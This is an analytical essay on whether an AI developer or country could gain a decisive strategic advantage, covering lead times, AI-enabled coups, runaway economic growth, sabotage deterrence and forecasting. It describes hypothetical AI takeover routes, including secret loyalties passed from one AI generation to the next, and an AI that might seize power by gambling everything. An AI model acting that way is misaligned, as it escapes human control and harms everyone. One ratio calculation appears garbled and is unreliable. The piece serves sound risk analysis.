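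By this yardstick, a three-month lead is decisive only if progress is 120 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, and a seven-month lead only if it is about 50 times as fast. In Kokotajlo's scenario the leader is six months ahead, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. That implies a speed-up of 30 to 300 times, well above the range he began with. The yardstick is also uncertain, because no country has fought a world 30 years behind it, and Kokotajlo acknowledged that he is not a historian.

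He expected the leader to stay ahead by using everyone's public discoveries while keeping its own secret. Britain had tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but he thought one company would leak much less than a whole economy. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, and still took four years longer to build its own.

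Kokotajlo later decided that the argument had a serious flaw. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but a car that started three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead. If most progress comes from public discoveries, which help both projects, the lead in time shrinks.

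Suppose rivals would need three months at today's pace to discover the leader's secret ideas. If public research makes everyone five times faster and the leader's stock of secrets does not grow, they would need 18 days. The delay formula gives a similar result. If better methods spread to everyone and arrived five times as fast, a follower now seven months behind would be about two months behind. The 15 months in the earlier example therefore depend on B getting no benefit from A's faster research until B automates its own.

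Kokotajlo concluded that a decisive advantage is less likely the more widely AI progress is spread. But he still thought that doing 30% of the important research at the start of a take-off lasting several years would probably be enough for one company to gain such an advantage, and that a decisive advantage was probably more likely than in earlier technological revolutions.

### Countries and companies

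Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight a government, because it might take one over through lobbying, activism and some "skullduggery".

The distribution of computing power gives some support to Christiano's distinction. Google, the largest owner, has about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but five American companies together own most of it. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI could do most work, a country's economic power would depend largely on how much AI it could run. By that measure, the United States leads other countries by much more than any company leads its competitors, provided the government can direct those five companies.

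### Seizing a state

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group could use AI to take control of a country. Today even dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Forethought describes three ways AI could remove this check.

- Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only them.
- The head of an AI company could build in a secret loyalty, which each generation of AI then passes on to the next until it reaches military systems.
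- A few people could have sole access to AI that is better than any human at designing weapons, hacking and planning.

The group would not need to be stronger than the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the fight. Forethought thinks the risk is much higher if one AI project is far ahead of the others, but still serious if several are equally good.

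Seizing a state takes much less power than dominating the world, so evidence that AI makes coups easier is not in itself evidence for a decisive advantage. A coup would give its leaders that advantage if they seized the country that led in AI and that country could already dominate the others.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also gain a decisive advantage without using force, by growing until the rest of the world's economy was tiny in comparison. Economies now grow roughly exponentially, so two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Forethought argues that once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, and growth would keep accelerating. Its simplest model is

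$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is the economy's starting size and $k$ sets how fast growth accelerates. A larger economy grows faster from the beginning. If two economies start at 60 and 40, and the larger one grows at 10% a year at first, the model gives these sizes.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
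| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The larger economy would become infinite in year 10. That is impossible, so the model can describe only a period before growth reaches physical limits. Whether one country could outgrow the others depends on how long that period lasts.

Trade changes the result. The United States produces about 25% of world output, and if everyone gained the technology together, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks a country could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. This calculation multiplies the ratio of US output to everyone else's, since multiplying the 25% share by eight would give 200%.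 The ratio would rise from 1 to 3 to 8 to 3, which is 73% of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Forethought's most serious doubt is about copying, since followers can adopt inventions without paying to discover them. Japan and China caught up this way in the twentieth century. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign firms build advanced machines, which would then be abroad. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks this is most likely to happen through a group of allies that restricts exports to authoritarian countries. The White House's plan for dominance through exports would instead spread the technology,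 at least to the countries that are allowed to buy.

### What could stop a leader

A leader's discoveries can leak to rivals, and its products can be copied. *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a post about an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, argues that AI capabilities have historically spread quickly and that rivals, and eventually open-weight models, will gain similar skills. If this is right, no single developer will keep the advantage, but small groups will find it easier to attack important systems.

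Leaks might also become rarer. One reader argued in the LessWrong forum discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that once AI systems do all the research, no humans will know the secrets and no human spy will get near them. A head start of years, or perhaps months, would then be enough to give even a small country a decisive advantage, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade. Kokotajlo had assumed only that leaks would not become much more common.

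Rivals may try to stop a leader before it gains a decisive advantage. In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage an AI project that threatens to give another state control. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. It requires rivals to notice the threat in time and be able to reach the data centres, and both become harder if research suddenly accelerates.

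The American monopoly on atomic weapons, which lasted four years and did not lead to world domination, is the closest precedent for an unused advantage. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that an AI system might not hold back as people did, because it might not share their reluctance to bet everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. That is a reason to treat a human government and an AI acting on its own as separate cases, and forecasters who predict a decisive advantage should specify which they mean.

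Physical limits also matter. No country can make advanced chips alone, and in Forethought's own illustration, output falls to a third of its previous level if trade stops suddenly. New weapons have to be built and tested, and robots need factories. An AI that designs a weapon in a day does not save much time if the weapon takes two years to produce.

Governments could also shut down a private project, or take it over and give it unlimited money, as Kokotajlo thought possible. A takeover would end the company's advantage but might create one for the state. Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, co-wrote *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence that he discussed on a Lawfare podcast. Under the plan, the United States and China would make their AI research highly transparent to each other, which would make it much harder for either to get ahead in secret.

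### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The argument so far assumes that AI can make AI research much faster, and this assumption has the most current evidence. AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and later 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. OpenAI's research organisation records 3.1 workdays of AI agent work for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In June 2026 the agents were still doing less work than the humans.

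These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. If AI does a share *p* of the work and does it *a* times as fast, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/a}$$

The Decoder reports that Google completed a complex code migration six times faster than it could have a year earlier. If coding took 30% of researchers' time and AI made all of it six times faster, research overall would speed up by a third. Even if AI did its share instantly, it would have to do 80% of the work to make research five times faster. The rest includes waiting for experiments to finish, which depends on computing power. These calculations may be too pessimistic, because researchers can change their methods to rely more on the tasks AI speeds up.

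The most direct evidence comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

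In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that it had also helped Google release models faster.

Both statements could be true. If progress gets harder as models improve, Google might need a lot of help from AI just to keep a steady pace. Faster releases also do not show that research is faster, since a company can release smaller improvements more often. The October report deserves more weight on speed because it gave a specific finding, while an executive has an obvious reason to sound optimistic in an interview. But Google also has a reason to be cautious about reporting that its AI has reached a dangerous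 threshold.

Opinions about the future differ more than these findings do. In *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues note that some observers take AI's growing role in the laboratories as evidence that full automation of AI research is coming. The writer Ramez Naam argued the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Google and OpenAI have so far published nothing that shows anything near a fivefold speed-up, but the evidence would look much the same in the last few months before one.

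### What the antitrust record can add

The record of competition regulators is evidence about how long leads last and how often unexpected rivals appear. Regulators failed to predict car clubs like DriveNow, and the FTC gave too little weight to TikTok in its case against Meta. Among AI developers, the best open-weight models have usually been three to seven months behind the leading models. A forecast that nobody will be able to catch up therefore needs strong evidence.

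A short lag between the leader and its rivals may not prevent a decisive advantage. Competition officials usually look about two years ahead, but an actor with such an advantage might need only months to use it. A seven-month lag hardly matters to someone buying a chatbot, but if research ran five times as fast and the lag did not shrink, the leader would be ahead by almost three years of progress at the current pace.

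The record contains little evidence about research that reinforces itself. The nearest parallel is the network effect that kept Android and iOS ahead in smartphone software, but smartphones don't develop the next generation of smartphones. The record also doesn't cover the use of force. Every company in it stayed subject to courts and governments, and none had AI that could replace soldiers or do research on its own. Merging companies are therefore the wrong reference class for a company that has such AI, and the fact that none has overthrown a government is little evidence about whether that company could. Past military leads would be a better reference class for that part of the argument, although there have been few of them and historians disagree about why they ended.

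Regulators' forecasts about prices and AI partnerships have often been wrong, but that is a poor reason to dismiss the claim that one developer or state will gain a decisive advantage. Regulators did not make that claim, and their errors about supermarket prices would have been just as likely whether or not it was true, so those errors should not change an estimate of its probability.

It would be equally wrong to believe the claim because regulators failed to foresee Google's rise. That failure is a good reason not to assume that new competitors will soon displace a leading AI company, but Google's long dominance did not stop the courts from ruling against it in the search case.

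### Why multiplying the steps can mislead

One way to estimate the chance of a decisive advantage is to multiply the probabilities of each step. For example, someone might give a 50% chance that one actor leads by at least three months when AI takes over most research, 40% that research then speeds up enough, 30% that the leader keeps its lead, and 10% that it can turn the lead into overwhelming power. The product is 0.6%.

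That is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. People often estimate each step separately, even though the steps tend to succeed or fail together. The next example supposes that AI research will be either easy or hard to automate, and that this affects all four steps.

| | Chance | Each step | All four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research is easy to automate | 20% | 80% | 41% |
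| Research is hard to automate | 80% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Average | | 24% | 8.2% |

Someone who estimated each of the four steps separately would give each a 24% chance and multiply them to get 0.3%. The right answer is 8.2%, about 25 times as high. This method could also give too high an answer if one step made another less likely. For example, faster research might frighten rival governments into acting sooner.

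The estimate also depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. Someone who gives each of four steps an 80% chance gets 41%, but someone who divides the same argument into eight steps and still gives each 80% gets 17%. When a step is divided in two, each half should be more likely than the original step, but forecasters easily forget to adjust. As with forecasts of entry, the product covers only one route to the outcome, and several developers and countries could each try to outgrow their rivals, seize a state or gain a military lead.

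The figures in these examples are illustrative, and the record does not contain enough evidence for a real estimate. They show why a single figure is of little use unless the forecaster explains how the steps depend on one another. Even an accurate figure of 1% would justify a precaution if failing to take it would do 99 times as much harm as taking it unnecessarily. Forethought's suggestions include buying military AI from several providers and giving several independent groups access to the best models. Both require more than one capable developer, a condition that a competition regulator can help preserve.

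### Claims that could fail sooner

A decisive advantage may not be directly observable, so a reader can learn more by scoring claims about its early steps. One such claim is that Google will report that its AI has crossed one of the company's thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both thresholds as not reached. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, estimates a roughly 31% chance that Google will report a crossing before the end of 2027.

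Another claim is that, on 31 December 2028, one developer's best public model will be at least 12 months ahead of every other developer's on Epoch AI's index. In September, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5 by 3 points, or less than three months of progress. The earlier claim that all developers outside the top five would be 12 months behind was given 20%. This one should be much less likely, because the other four leaders would also have to fall behind. About 5% seems reasonable, with a range of 2% to 10%.

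If Google reports a crossing by the end of 2027, the estimate should rise to about 10%, and otherwise it should fall to a little under 3%. Public tests could miss the most important case, in which leading companies keep their best systems to themselves. Kokotajlo expected them to "go quiet" in this way, so a sudden halt in releases from one of them would be a reason to raise the estimate, even if the index showed no change.
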